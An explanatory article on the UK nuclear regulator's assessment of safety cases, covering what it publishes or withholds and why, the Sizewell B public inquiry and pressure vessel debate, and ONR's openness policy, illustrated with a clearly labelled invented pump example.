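# Publishing regulators' assessments of safety cases: disclosure and commercial confidentiality

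## What regulators write about a safety case, and why some of it is withheld

A safety case is the set of documents in which a company argues, with evidence, that its hazardous plant or activity is safe enough. British nuclear operators and offshore oil and gas operators must write one, and other countries ask for much the same thing under other names. The company sends its case to a permissioning regulator, whose consent it needs before it may start or continue the work. The regulator's staff read part of the case, ask questions about it, write down their judgement, and then give or refuse consent. Depending on the country and industry, outsiders such as nearby residents, engineers at other firms, journalists and campaigners may get to read all of this paperwork, some of it, or only the final decision.

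The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, publishes much of the guidance its inspectors use, so outsiders can follow its procedure fairly closely. *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) uses "permissioning" to mean ONR's handling of any request to start, continue, change or stop an activity that needs its approval. Inspectors first determine whether the request needs a decision from them. They then decide how much work it needs, given the hazard, sample the evidence, propose a decision, have colleagues challenge it, and tell the company. Similar regimes cover explosives, work with asbestos and sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals.

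ONR regulates projects on nuclear sites through hold points, which are stages that a company may not go beyond without ONR's permission. Some hold points are based on powers in the site licence, and a company that defies those powers commits an offence. Others, as ONR explains in *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), are based only on the company's own procedures, in which it has agreed to wait. ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for a decision.

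ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide of June 2026, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", and uses the term for all the documents that make up the argument. Each strand has a claim (for example, that the fuel will keep its radioactive contents sealed in), an argument for believing the claim, and evidence such as test results or calculations. The company that submits the case, which the law calls the duty holder, must also show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. The top document is an overall safety report, which should make sense on its own. Reports on particular facilities come below it, and analyses, experimental data and maintenance records form the lowest tier. That tier also includes reliability data, according to ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the guide for inspectors that the 2026 one replaced.

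The duty holder owns the safety case and is supposed to be its main user. ONR wants operators, maintainers and managers to be able to run the plant from it, and treats the regulator as a secondary reader. The public does not appear among the intended readers.

### The papers a review produces

| Document, in order | Who writes it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The duty holder, or the designer of the plant | The duty holder |
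| Supporting analyses and data | The duty holder's engineers, contractors and equipment makers | The duty holder answers for them; a supplier may keep rights in its own data |
| Questions and answers | ONR's inspectors ask, the duty holder replies | Each side owns its own letters; ONR files both |
| Assessment reports | ONR's specialist inspectors | ONR |
| Project assessment report | ONR's lead inspector for the request | ONR |
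| Decision notice | An ONR official with authority to sign | ONR issues it and the duty holder acts on it |

An assessment report is the regulator's written judgement on all or part of a safety case. In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) advises specialist inspectors to work out what they expect to find before they read much of the submission, because a reader who starts with the company's text tends to miss what the company left out. Inspectors seldom read everything and concentrate on what is important, new or uncertain. They may also take a "deep thin slice", following one narrow claim through its chain of references to the raw data. If an inspector accepts a point on the company's spoken assurance alone, the record should name the person who gave it.

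The specialist then rates the submission green, amber or red. The rating applies to the case as the company formally submitted it, before ONR's questions led to any improvement, so it partly reflects how well the company checked its own work. ONR records shortfalls that can wait as "regulatory issues", numbered from level 1 (the most serious) to level 4, and tracks them until the company has dealt with them. The lead inspector brings the specialist advice together in the project assessment report and recommends a decision. The decision notice, which on a nuclear site ONR calls a licence instrument, is generally a short formal document.

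### One doubt, followed through the file

In an invented example, a company wants to restart a reactor after fitting two new standby cooling pumps. In its safety case, the company claims that each pump will fail to start no more than once in 1,000 attempts, and cites the maker's record of three failures in 4,000 test starts. A specialist inspector checks the maker's table and finds that 3,000 of the starts, and only one of the failures, were for an older model. The model the company bought failed twice in 1,000 starts, which is double the claimed maximum rate.

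The inspector sends a question. The company replies that a faulty relay caused both failures, that the maker has since changed the relay, and that the reactor needs only one of the two pumps anyway. The inspector repeats the safety calculation with the worse figure, finds that the case still holds, rates the submission green, and opens a level 4 issue to request monthly test starts over the next year. ONR agrees to the restart.

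If ONR publishes only the decision notice, readers learn that it agreed to the restart and when, but not whether any inspector had doubts.

The project assessment report adds a sentence or a paragraph about the pumps, which records that a specialist found a shortfall in the reliability data, judged it minor and opened an issue. A local councillor who reads this can ask next year whether the company has closed the issue. But without the figures, nobody can tell whether the specialist was right to call the shortfall minor.

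A reader with the whole file can redo the assessment. Two failures in 1,000 starts is thin evidence, consistent at the usual 95 per cent level with a true failure rate as high as one in 160. The protection a second pump adds also depends on the two pumps failing independently, and both contain the same relay. An engineer at another plant might know that the replacement relay fails too. The inspector may or may not have considered all this, and only someone with the assessment report, the company's answer and the maker's table could find out.

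In July 2025 ONR approved about 25 planned shipments of contaminated waste, in concrete-lined drums, from Harwell to Sellafield. Its project assessment report, *Nuclear Restoration Services Limited TN Gemini* (2025), explains why. The company had shown the transport package to be safe for only 21 days after closure, because flammable gas could build up inside it, and only at temperatures down to −10 °C. Keeping within both limits depends on staff following instructions. ONR's human factors specialist thought the company's quality plans could do more to ensure this, but opened a level 4 issue instead of holding up the approval, because the rules were simple and past shipments had kept within the time limits. The cold would matter only in winter, which left time to improve the plans.

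The public can read the doubt and the reasons for letting it pass, and can argue with them. The published text leaves out the changes the specialist wanted and the company's quality plans. It lists the specialist's report, and the e-mails in which the company answered ONR's early questions, only by title and reference number. The executive summary omits the point, and a later section reads "There are no matters arising from ONR's work", although the issue was still open, so a hurried reader would think that nobody had found a problem.

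### Grounds for withholding

In the invented case, the maker of the pump would probably object first. Its failure table cost money to compile, rivals could use it without paying, and customers could use it to negotiate a lower price. ONR and the environmental regulators define commercially confidential information in ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023), which governs public comment on new reactor designs. They define it as a trade secret, or other information that the company has marked as such, whose disclosure would harm the company's commercial interests or would be likely to. (US nuclear rules call it proprietary information.) The company has little reason to mark sparingly. A bad failure record could also count as confidential because disclosing it would harm the maker's sales, even though the failures are the reason a neighbour of the plant would want to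 see it.

The law on disclosure is strictest where security is concerned. Part 8 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act* (2001) defines sensitive nuclear information to include information about enriching uranium, or that could be used to enrich it. The definition also covers information about activities at nuclear sites and other nuclear premises, if the Secretary of State thinks that information needs protection in the interests of national security. ONR gives a plainer working definition in *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024), as information about activities at civil nuclear premises that would be of value to an adversary planning a hostile act. Under the 2001 Act, anyone who discloses information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site, either intending to do so or being reckless about it, faces up to seven years in prison. Contractors who hold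 sensitive nuclear information must also protect it, and ONR inspects them, sometimes unannounced, according to its web page *Sensitive Nuclear Information*.

Publishing a safety case could help someone commit sabotage or theft. A good fault analysis lists what has to go wrong before radiation escapes, which is as useful to a saboteur as to a critic. ONR therefore says that safety cases and engineering documents may be sensitive where they would let a malicious person work out how to cause a release. ONR draws the line by level of detail, so not every safety case is secret. A company may reveal that its site contains a "vital area", a place where sabotage could have grave radiological consequences, but not where that area is. Similarly, general policies on computer systems are open, while network diagrams, firewall rules and the results of test break-ins can be sensitive.

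Export control is meant to stop foreign states or groups from using information to build their own nuclear equipment. It covers specific information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled nuclear goods. Posting such information on a website makes it available to every country, so a company may have to remove a passage even if it would not interest a competitor or help a saboteur.

Personal data is the simplest reason for withholding material. Regulators remove names, telephone numbers and signatures to protect people's privacy and to spare inspectors from harassment. In the shipment report, the names of the author and recipients are blanked out. Readers usually lose little, although they can less easily tell whether the same inspector has dealt with the same company for years.

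The last ground, frankness, protects the relationship between inspectors and companies more than any particular fact. Inspectors want companies to share unfinished plans and doubts early, while changes are still easy to make. An engineer who expects a letter to be published may telephone instead, or have a lawyer review the draft. ONR already lists a "good news culture", meaning text that plays down difficulties or argues them away, among the symptoms of a poor safety case, and the fear is that publication would produce more of it. The fear is reasonable, but frankness is also the easiest ground to abuse, because almost any embarrassing letter was written frankly.

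### Two routes to the public, and two ways of holding back

Proactive publication means that the regulator or the company releases a document without being asked. Companies that submit a new reactor design for ONR's review before anyone has chosen a site must publish their own submissions this way, after removing commercial, export-controlled and security material. Disclosure on request happens only after someone applies under a freedom of information or environmental information law. These laws provide exemptions for most of the concerns above, but many of the exemptions don't apply when the public interest in disclosure is stronger. The difference matters in practice because a person has to know or guess that a document exists before requesting it, and the reference list of a published summary is often the best place to find out.

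On either route, the holder of a document can withhold all of it or redact it, which means removing or blacking out passages. ONR removed only personal data from *NS-TAST-GD-082* (2022), a guide to assessing companies' submissions under the radiation emergency regulations, when it released the guide to someone who had noticed it was missing from ONR's website and asked for a copy. In the pump case, redaction might remove the maker's figures but leave the inspector's reasoning. Withholding the whole assessment report would hide both, along with the fact that the figures had mattered.

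### What the two sides disagree about

People who favour publication say that outside readers find errors and that reviewers work more carefully when they expect others to read their work. *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, objected to the idea that the United States should copy Britain's offshore safety cases after the 2010 oil spill. It described a system in which "overworked government officials examine these confidential documents" with little outside check. ONR's own guidance gives the argument for publication some support. If inspectors sample, most safety cases contain pages that nobody outside the company has read, and Dallas observes that omissions are often the most serious shortcomings. ONR also has an enhanced procedure for exceptional decisions, in which colleagues give separate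 written opinions without conferring, and likely outside scrutiny or media coverage can trigger it. The prospect of outside readers evidently changes how ONR works, at least slightly, but it is harder to say whether it improves ONR's decisions.

The opposing view is that publication mostly takes up time and makes people write more guardedly. Someone, often an engineer who could be reviewing the plant, has to check every page against each of the grounds for withholding. Outsiders cannot walk round the site to check what they read, and Dallas warns inspectors that the plant may not match its paperwork. Inspectors already face challenge from peer review inside ONR and from the possibility that a judge or a public inquiry will go through their records.

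Timing may matter a great deal, and neither argument covers it in much detail. Operators carry out a full review of a safety case about every ten years. Under ONR's indicative timetable, the regulator confirms its view about a year after the operator submits the review. ONR may then publish its assessment, where it thinks this appropriate, some 15 to 18 months after submission. A reader who spots the relay in the published assessment is three to six months too late to affect the decision, but could still make the inspector more careful next time.

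## The Sizewell B inquiry: a reactor safety case examined in public

At the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, outsiders could read a reactor's safety case and question the applicant's witnesses about it in public before the decision. Today, outsiders usually read a regulator's published assessment after the regulator has decided. The applicant was the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that ran the power stations of England and Wales. It wanted to build Britain's first civil pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. This type of reactor uses water at high pressure to carry heat away from the fuel, whereas Britain's existing nuclear power stations all used gas.

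Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, held the inquiry from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985 and delivered his report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1986), on 5 December 1986. He examined the reactor's safety but could only make recommendations. The Secretary of State for Energy would decide whether to consent to the station, and the Board also needed a site licence from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, which was then part of the Health and Safety Executive.

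### What the objectors had in front of them

In February 1982 Lord Tanlaw asked the government to confirm that the inquiry would get every consultant's report on Sizewell B, unabridged and unedited. The government gave a narrower reply, recorded in Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. The Board intended to publish a full statement of its case that April, including its reference design and its pre-construction safety report (the safety case for a plant before building starts). A study of the pressure vessel was due shortly. These documents would leave out only "a small amount" of commercially confidential information, some of which presumably belonged to Westinghouse, the American company behind the design. An objector had no obvious way to check whether the missing passages were important.

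By the end, the inquiry had sat for 340 days and received about 5,000 documents, according to Hansard for March 1986.

The inquiry did not have the Inspectorate's own verdict. A Commons committee had recommended that the Inspectorate should license the site before the inquiry opened, and the government had agreed, but the Inspectorate was far from ready. Hansard records that in January 1987, almost two years after the hearings ended, a minister told MPs the assessment needed another two or three months. In a debate in February 1987, also reported in Hansard, Labour's energy spokesman, Stanley Orme, complained that the Board had not yet submitted a pre-construction safety report to the Inspectorate. He probably meant the final version, since the Board had promised one to the inquiry five years earlier. Orme also quoted what the chief inspector had told MPs about the Inspectorate's shortage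 of staff: "We chose to keep up the standards and delay the new projects."

Objectors could attack the Board's safety case, but they could not test the regulator's final judgement on it, because the Inspectorate had not yet made one. The delay did, however, allow the Inspectorate to act on what came out of the hearings. It promised to consider Layfield's comments before issuing a licence, and in December 1987 it told ministers that it had put two of his recommendations into effect through licence conditions.

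### How cross-examination worked

Witnesses submitted written statements, called proofs of evidence, and then answered questions aloud while a daily transcript recorded what they said. Four expert assessors helped Layfield with the technical evidence, and the inquiry had its own counsel. For *Sizewell B*, the main academic study of the inquiry, O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988) attended the major hearings, interviewed the leading parties and sat in on smaller side-room meetings.

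Cross-examination differs from written comment mainly in allowing follow-up questions. If an objector writes that the invented pump maker's three failures in 4,000 test starts seem to be weak evidence, the written reply may be that the figures meet the relevant standard. A barrister can ask how many of the 4,000 starts were on the model now being fitted, and the transcript will show if the witness does not know.

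But the barrister has to know that there are two models. In *Meeting of closed minds*, an attack on the inquiry, the economist Kay recalled a Board witness who distinguished "open expertise" from "closed expertise", meaning matters on which only the Board was competent to judge. Lord Bruce of Donington, opening for Labour in the Lords debate of March 1987 (Hansard), praised Layfield's impartiality but said he had been forced to rely on the Board's assurances about things that might have taken years to establish independently.

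### Could the pressure vessel burst?

The hardest safety question concerned the reactor pressure vessel, a steel container roughly 4 metres across with walls about 200 millimetres thick, which holds the fuel and the water that cools it. Most of a reactor's safety case depends on backups, such as a second pump that starts if the first fails, but the vessel has no backup. If it burst, it might no longer hold the water supplied by the emergency cooling system.

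A safety case for such a part has to include an argument that failure is too unlikely to plan for. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases*, a paper by a British technical advisory group, gives the usual target as less than one failure in 10 million years of operation. The demonstrated rate for ordinary pressure vessels is about one in 100,000 years, a hundred times higher. Operating experience alone could never show that a vessel meets the target, because at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence that would take about 30 million vessel-years without a failure, or 400 vessels running for 75,000 years. Engineers also have to rely on metallurgy, calculation and inspection, so the argument depends on how far those should be trusted.

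The most formidable sceptic was Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist known for his work on fracture and, until 1974, the government's chief scientific adviser. He raised his concerns inside government in 1973 and with a Commons committee the following year. A crack in thick steel may run through the metal before it causes a detectable leak. Neutrons from the core gradually embrittle the steel, and a sudden flood of cold water from an emergency cooling system adds stress. In the simplest model, a crack runs when the stress multiplied by the square root of the crack's length exceeds a limit set by the steel's toughness, so steel that has lost half its toughness can tolerate a crack only a quarter as long. Cottrell wanted strict control of manufacture and repeated ultrasonic inspection, in which technicians look for echoes from flaws inside the metal.

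The Atomic Energy Authority, the state research body, responded to Cottrell by setting up a study group under Walter Marshall, which included scientists from outside the Authority and reported in 1976 and 1982. Its task was to show that makers could keep dangerous flaws out of the steel, that inspectors could find any that got in, and that the vessel could survive those too small to find. Cottrell was still uneasy in 1980. Soon afterwards, according to Hirsch's tribute to him, he declared that a sufficiently robust case could be made. Hirsch, who had served on the study group and so was partly judging his own work, writes that the Marshall report and Cottrell's endorsement had "a major impact" on both the inquiry and the Inspectorate's approval.

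Marshall's position was more awkward. He also led the task force that settled the Sizewell B design, and in 1982 he became chairman of the Board (Churchill Archives Centre, 2025). By the time the hearings opened, he was running the company that needed his study as its main reassurance about the vessel. This made publishing the study more valuable, because other metallurgists could check the reasoning without having to trust him.

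Layfield accepted the Board's case. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1991), a minister reported Layfield's conclusion that the risk of the vessel exploding was "extremely remote". Ken Livingstone, a Labour MP, had asked to see studies of what such an explosion would do to property and land. The minister replied that nobody had made any because the risk was so remote. That is consistent, but without such studies, a reader who doubts the probability cannot judge how much damage would follow if the Board was wrong.

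The vessel argument changed what British regulators expect. ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024) describes the Sizewell B case as a precedent with two parts. The Board first had to show that it had produced a sound vessel by meeting an established design code and going beyond it, for instance by designing the vessel so that inspectors could examine it properly. It then had to demonstrate the vessel's soundness by calculating what flaws it could tolerate and by using "qualified" inspection, a method that had passed a test of its ability to find flaws. ONR's later target for new designs is that the largest tolerable flaw at the end of the plant's life, allowing for embrittlement, should be at least twice the size of the smallest detectable flaw after growth. If inspection reliably finds flaws of 10 millimetres and these might grow to 13, the steel should tolerate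 flaws of 26 millimetres.

It is less clear how much of this came from the inquiry. ONR credits a succession of expert groups, and Cottrell had changed his mind before Layfield heard any evidence. A qualified critic's open dissent and the published technical reply to it seem to have improved the vessel more than cross-examination did. The prospect of a public hearing may have encouraged the Board to have that reply ready.

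The weakest part of the argument came into question in 2012, when inspectors found thousands of small cracks in the steel of two Belgian reactor vessels, at Doel and Tihange. The original factory inspectors should have found and reported them, and nobody has explained why they did not. Sizewell B had the only similar vessel operating in Britain. Its operator reviewed the manufacturing and inspection records and put the review on its website. ONR (2013) announced the preliminary finding that Sizewell B's inspections could detect such flaws and had found none. ONR later accepted a fuller justification from the operator, which proposed extra inspections.

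### The bill, and who could afford to take part

The inquiry cost about £2.5 million to run, split between the Department of Energy and the Board (Hansard, 2002). By the end of October 1984, the Board's share was roughly £1.57 million and the Department's £396,000 (Hansard, November 1984). These sums exclude what the parties spent on lawyers, experts and preparation. O'Riordan and colleagues put the minimum cost at £25 million, plus two and a quarter years of professional time and unpaid effort. That £25 million is about 1.6 per cent of the £1,550 million that Orme gave as the Board's estimate for the station.

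The Board could pass its costs on to its customers, including those who objected, but the objectors had to raise their own money and asked for public funds. At a preliminary meeting in June 1982, counsel for Friends of the Earth argued that the public would not regard the inquiry as fair if the Board's opponents could not afford to test its case. Suffolk county council's policy committee also supported funding. Layfield passed the objectors' arguments to Nigel Lawson, the Energy Secretary, in July, and Hansard's *Sizewell Reactor Inquiry* records Lawson's refusal. In 1984 the government restated the principle that it did not pay the costs of parties to public inquiries.

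The refusal mattered more at Sizewell than it would have at an ordinary planning inquiry, because publishing 5,000 documents does little to help a group that cannot pay a metallurgist to read them. But Kay thought lack of money was only part of the problem. He said the big campaign groups had nothing useful to offer on the station's economics and felt threatened when Layfield's team hired consultants to clarify the issues. He wanted inquiries to investigate for themselves, with their own powers and staff, instead of choosing between the cases put by two sets of barristers.

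### The promise to publish

Layfield recommended that the Board publish the final pre-construction safety report and the final safety review in full. Peter Walker, who had succeeded Lawson, gave his consent for the station on 12 March 1987 and answered the recommendation in a letter to the Board's chairman the same day. He accepted it "in principle", as a junior minister explained in Hansard for April 1987, and urged the Board to publish both reports, subject to commercial sensitivity, as soon as possible after submitting them to the Inspectorate.

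Publication "in full" had become publication "within commercial limits", and Walker had urged the Board to publish but had not ordered it to. He also let the Board decide, at least initially, what was commercially sensitive. The promise covered only the Board's own documents, so readers would get the applicant's argument but not necessarily the Inspectorate's reasons for accepting it.

In December 1987, an MP asked about progress. According to Hansard, the Board replied that the version of the pre-construction report on which the Inspectorate had issued the licence would be publicly available by the end of the year, except for commercially sensitive material. The answer did not mention the final safety review. It is unclear whether the Board met its deadline or how much it cut.

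The evidence from the inquiry itself is better preserved. The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry* series includes indexed transcripts, statements and supporting documents. The US nuclear regulator's public library also holds 530 pages of the Central Electricity Generating Board's *Sizewell B Power Station Public Inquiry* papers, catalogued as a safety report under what appears to be the number of a 1983 US freedom of information request.

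### How safe is tolerable?

Layfield concluded, according to Walker's summary to the Commons (Hansard, 12 March 1987), that there was good confidence that Sizewell B would be "sufficiently safe to be tolerable", which is a weaker claim than that it would be safe. He weighed the risks to health and the damage to the local landscape against the expected economic benefit to the country, and judged the benefit large enough. Such a judgement requires some agreement on how much risk people should have to accept, and engineers and inspectors had largely settled that among themselves. Layfield found that the public and politicians had not yet thought enough about how the industry's safety was regulated, according to the Liberal MP Simon Hughes (Hansard, January 1987).

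One part of Layfield's fourth recommendation therefore called on the Health and Safety Executive to produce a consultative document as a high priority. The Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. It proposed that a yearly chance of death above about one in 10,000 for a member of the public would be intolerable whatever the benefits, and that one below about one in a million would be broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an operator would have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

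ONR's inspectors still use upper and lower levels of this kind, with the same duty in between. They also scale these levels to the size of the accident, so an accident with 100 times the consequences should be 100 times less frequent. This is part of the reason pressure vessels are held to such a high standard. The 1988 paper probably helped outside readers more than anything else that followed the inquiry, because anyone who finds a risk figure in a published safety case can compare it with a public standard and can also object to the standard.

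### Ritual or scrutiny?

Early verdicts on the inquiry report were often generous. The Spectator's *Decide for Sizewell* (1987), published five days after the 3,000-page report, called the report a masterpiece of lucidity and doubted that it had left out any reasonable objection. O'Riordan and colleagues, who had watched the whole process, were more hesitant. They described the final political decision as inevitable and thought nobody would ever know how much the inquiry had saved by producing a safer or cheaper reactor.

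Kay judged the inquiry "a comprehensive waste of time and money" because it approved a station that made no economic sense. The Board's elaborate model of the electricity system rested on unrealistic assumptions about fuel prices and building costs, and 340 days of hearings failed to expose them. On Kay's account, the true economics became clear about three years later, when the government prepared to sell the industry. Ministers and directors learned that they would be personally liable for what they told investors, and the government dropped nuclear stations from the sale.

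Kay's criticism is about economics and doesn't apply directly to safety. If he is right, the inquiry got its assumptions about coal prices wrong even though other economists could challenge them, so there is little reason to think that barristers did better with fracture mechanics. Yet on safety the inquiry produced licence conditions, a published standard for risk and a transcript of what the Board's engineers had said, all of which people went on using. A ritual would not normally produce these, though it is harder to show that they required 340 days.

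### Safety leaves the planning inquiry

In November 1984, before the inquiry was over, one MP asked for an assurance that future nuclear inquiries would cover only the site and the need for the power. Another made much the same request when Walker announced his decision. Walker refused to bind future inquiries, though he added that Sizewell had established the full facts about this type of reactor. The next inquiry considered an earlier plan for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, which the Board's successors never carried out. It still heard evidence on the pressure vessel, and its inspector also found the risk of an explosion extremely remote.

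By the time developers proposed new reactors again, the government had separated the two questions. After an energy review in 2006, it asked the nuclear and environmental regulators to assess reactor designs before or alongside site licence applications. Written comments from the public replaced cross-examination. Under national planning policy, the examiners of the present Hinkley Point C and of Sizewell C were to assume that the safety regulators would do their job properly. The argument about the pressure vessel has hardly changed. ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 54356* (2026) covers the arrival of the second reactor's pressure vessel, which the developer classes as a component whose failure it cannot show to be tolerable. ONR's inspectors now examine that claim without a public hearing.

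The boundary between planning and safety is sometimes hard to find. Ministers approved Sizewell C in July 2022 against the advice of the five planning inspectors who had examined it. The campaign group TASC then brought a legal challenge over flood barriers that the site might need later in its life. TASC argues that the examination never assessed these barriers. It wants them assessed now so that alternatives can be considered, such as a higher platform, which would be impossible once the station is built. ONR has published specialist assessments from its licensing of Sizewell C, including one on internal hazards, but objectors have had no chance to cross-examine the specialists who wrote them.

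## The Office for Nuclear Regulation's published assessment reports

Without public hearings, outsiders learn how ONR reached a decision mainly from the documents it releases. The most useful is usually the project assessment report. ONR's web page *Project Assessment Reports* describes these reports as presenting "the case in support of a regulatory decision". A report is therefore likely to argue for the decision and may leave out some of what the specialists thought. Even so, some are very critical of the company.

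### What ONR releases and what the law requires

| Document | What outsiders can usually get | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Project assessment report | The report, online or on request | ONR lists it in its publication scheme |
| Specialist assessment reports | Full reports for some large projects, otherwise often only a summary | ONR's policy |
| Inspection reports | Executive summaries online, full reports on request | ONR's policy, then information law |
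| Guides for inspectors | The guides, online | ONR lists them in its publication scheme |
| Corporate plan, annual report and accounts | The whole document | The Energy Act 2013 |
| The duty holder's safety case | Nothing from ONR unless someone asks and no exemption applies | Information law |
| Letters and e-mails between ONR and the duty holder | Often only titles and reference numbers, unless someone asks | Information law |

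Little of the proactive publication is compulsory. ONR's *Policy for openness and transparency* (2025) lists the regulator's legal duties to inform the public in an appendix. Besides the corporate documents, the Energy Act requires ONR, in general terms, to provide information relevant to its purposes. Other regulations cover radiation emergencies, dangerous chemicals and the environmental effects of decommissioning reactors. None of the listed duties specifically requires ONR to publish its assessment of a safety case. One objective of the Energy Act was to create a transparent regulator, according to the *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* (2022), but that objective doesn't specify which documents ONR should release.

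The Freedom of Information Act comes closest to requiring ONR to publish its assessment reports. Under the Act, every public authority must have a publication scheme, which commits it to releasing certain kinds of information routinely. ONR adopted the Information Commissioner's model scheme and listed project assessment reports and internal guidance under the heading "How we make decisions". It did not list specialist assessment reports, safety cases or correspondence.

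Not every report covered by the scheme is easy to find. ONR's *Project Assessment Report request* (2025) records that ONR released one, apparently from 2019, to someone who had asked for it by its reference number. ONR's home page (June 2026, headlined *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*) describes publishing the executive summaries of inspection reports as part of being open. Someone who wanted the full inspection reports on the Springfields fuel factory also had to ask, and received 19 of them (*Inspection reports for Springfield Fuels*, 2025).

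ONR makes many decisions without writing a project assessment report. It requires one for a decision issued as a licence instrument. For lesser hold points, inspectors write a shorter "permissioning decision record", which may simply refer to other documents. If ONR takes a submission "for information only", the inspector tells the company, usually by e-mail, and the company may go ahead. ONR's permissioning procedure does not include a publication stage.

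Wider judgements about a company sometimes appear in documents that few local residents would think to read. One is DESNZ's *The United Kingdom’s Tenth National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (2026), which ONR wrote for the government's energy department under an international treaty on nuclear safety. In it, ONR discloses that it put Hartlepool power station under enhanced attention in March 2025, partly because it wanted better safety cases.

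### The openness policy

In March 2023 ONR published a policy on openness. It was thought to be the first from a national nuclear regulator, according to ONR's *Policy for openness and transparency published*. ONR had consulted on a draft for less than four weeks and received 28 responses, 12 of them from inside ONR. Most respondents supported the policy, but they were evenly divided on whether it would make ONR more open or increase confidence in the regulator (ONR, 2023).

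Some consultees wanted a public register on ONR's website listing every decision and the reports behind it, so that people would know what to ask for. Others wanted ONR to explain why it could not be more open in particular situations, such as investigations. They also asked for more information about waste disposal, new power stations and ONR's work on security. ONR replied that a register was one of several measures it was considering. Its 2025 revision of the policy lists what it makes available online, but does not include a register.

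The policy's main commitment is a "presumption of disclosure". ONR will proactively release information that it believes serves the public interest on balance, breaks no legal restriction and "can be supported by us". The last phrase means that collecting and publishing the information must be a cost-effective use of ONR's resources. ONR may also hold back information that could prejudice enforcement, help terrorists or cause a misunderstanding that increases public risk. Where material is classified, commercially sensitive or personal, ONR promises to release as much as it can.

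The current text makes stronger commitments in some places than ONR's *[Draft] Policy for openness and transparency with interested stakeholders and the public* (2022), and weaker ones in others. It promises a "clear and specific explanation" when ONR refuses a request, and minimal use of exemptions, neither of which was in the draft's section on disclosure. But it calls public access to ONR's reasons "right", where the draft called it "essential". ONR also dropped a sentence promising to explain how it had considered responses to formal consultations.

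The policy does not give the public a say in ONR's decisions, which ONR says it makes on technical grounds. An outside engineer will probably find the presumption of disclosure most useful to quote when requesting a report.

### How ONR clears a report for release

ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) examines whether the company behind Sizewell C was fit to hold a nuclear site licence. The report is about 150 pages long and includes a log of how it was prepared.

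Redaction starts in the first draft, where the author has to mark any sensitive nuclear information and commercially confidential information. In this case, the author had done so by 1 April 2022. A peer reviewer read the draft later that month, and the author dealt with the comments. The professional lead, a more senior inspector, accepted the report on 19 May, and ONR formally issued it on 27 June.

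The log has no step for the company to comment. Under ONR's permissioning guide, lead inspectors are to complete factual accuracy checks inside and outside ONR "as required" before issuing a licence instrument. The guide has no instruction to ask the company which passages are confidential. Inspectors presumably do ask, or work from the company's own markings, because they often can't otherwise know what competitors have already found out. Readers of the finished report can't tell whether the company requested a cut or whether ONR refused any requests.

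ONR reissued the report on 26 April 2023, ten months after the first issue, and the log describes the change only as "Publication review". Names and signatures are blank throughout, but the grades remain, so readers can see that a principal inspector wrote the report and a superintending inspector accepted it. ONR is less consistent when it answers requests. In the 2025 release of the older project assessment report, it removed job titles as well.

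The delay mattered because the report advised against granting the licence. The specialists were satisfied with most of the company's arrangements, but a shareholder agreement gave its parent company control of key safety and security policies. They rated the application red. ONR announced the problem on 11 July 2022, two weeks after the report was first issued, but the rest of the reasoning, on matters such as staffing and control of suppliers, apparently did not become public until the following spring.

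ONR can withhold whole reports, not only names, for security and commercial reasons. In 2024 someone asked for six documents, apparently about Sizewell B's dry store for used fuel, that were missing from ONR's website. ONR released three in June. Its reply about the other three is online under an unrelated title, *Plan of Action for Isle of Wight* (2024). ONR released a report on radioactive waste because it only summarised the equipment, which the American company Holtec had designed. It withheld the reports on fuel and on criticality (the danger of an accidental chain reaction), which described possible faults, the limits of the fuel and Holtec's techniques and materials.

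In its reply, ONR weighed the public interest and explained in some detail the harm it feared. It did not explain why it had to withhold the two reports in full instead of cutting the sensitive passages. Much of the inspectors' reasoning would probably be hard to follow without the figures, but a list of the questions they asked might have been safe to release. A requester can challenge such a refusal before the Information Commissioner.

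### What a reader can check about Sizewell B

ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) covers the ten-yearly review that EDF, Sizewell B's operator, submitted in January 2024. EDF concluded that the station was safe to run until at least 2035, and hopes to keep it running until 2055. ONR's specialists carried out 15 assessments and found the review adequate in 12 and inadequate in three, which covered faults, internal hazards and external hazards. ONR told EDF to resubmit those parts and said that until then it could not judge whether the station was suitable to operate safely for the whole of 2025 to 2035. It found no immediate safety concern that would require a shutdown.

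This one report gives an outside engineer a summary of all 15 assessments and the 16 findings that require more work from EDF, each with the number of the regulatory issue ONR will use to track it. EDF was to share a delivery plan by the end of July 2025, and the report recommends that ONR inspect EDF's progress on overdue work by January 2028.

Readers can also check the summary against the details. Inspectors gave seven of the 15 assessments an amber rating, which means "seek improvement" under ONR's guide to the mechanics of assessment. Only three assessments found the review inadequate, so at least four of the amber ones must have found it adequate. "Adequate" therefore evidently covers a wide range. The chemistry inspector, for instance, found "significant shortfalls" and eight topics that needed follow-up, but still called the chemistry work adequate.

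The appendix qualifies the summary's statement that ONR's inspectors had identified no concern requiring a shutdown. In it, the fault specialist explains that they had assessed EDF's review, not the safety case itself, and "as such" had identified no plant safety concerns requiring prompt attention. The external hazards specialist thought the implications for nuclear safety were unclear, because EDF had not properly worked out how severe a flood or heatwave the station should withstand. These statements are compatible with the summary, but someone who read only the first few pages might think ONR had checked the plant more thoroughly than it had.

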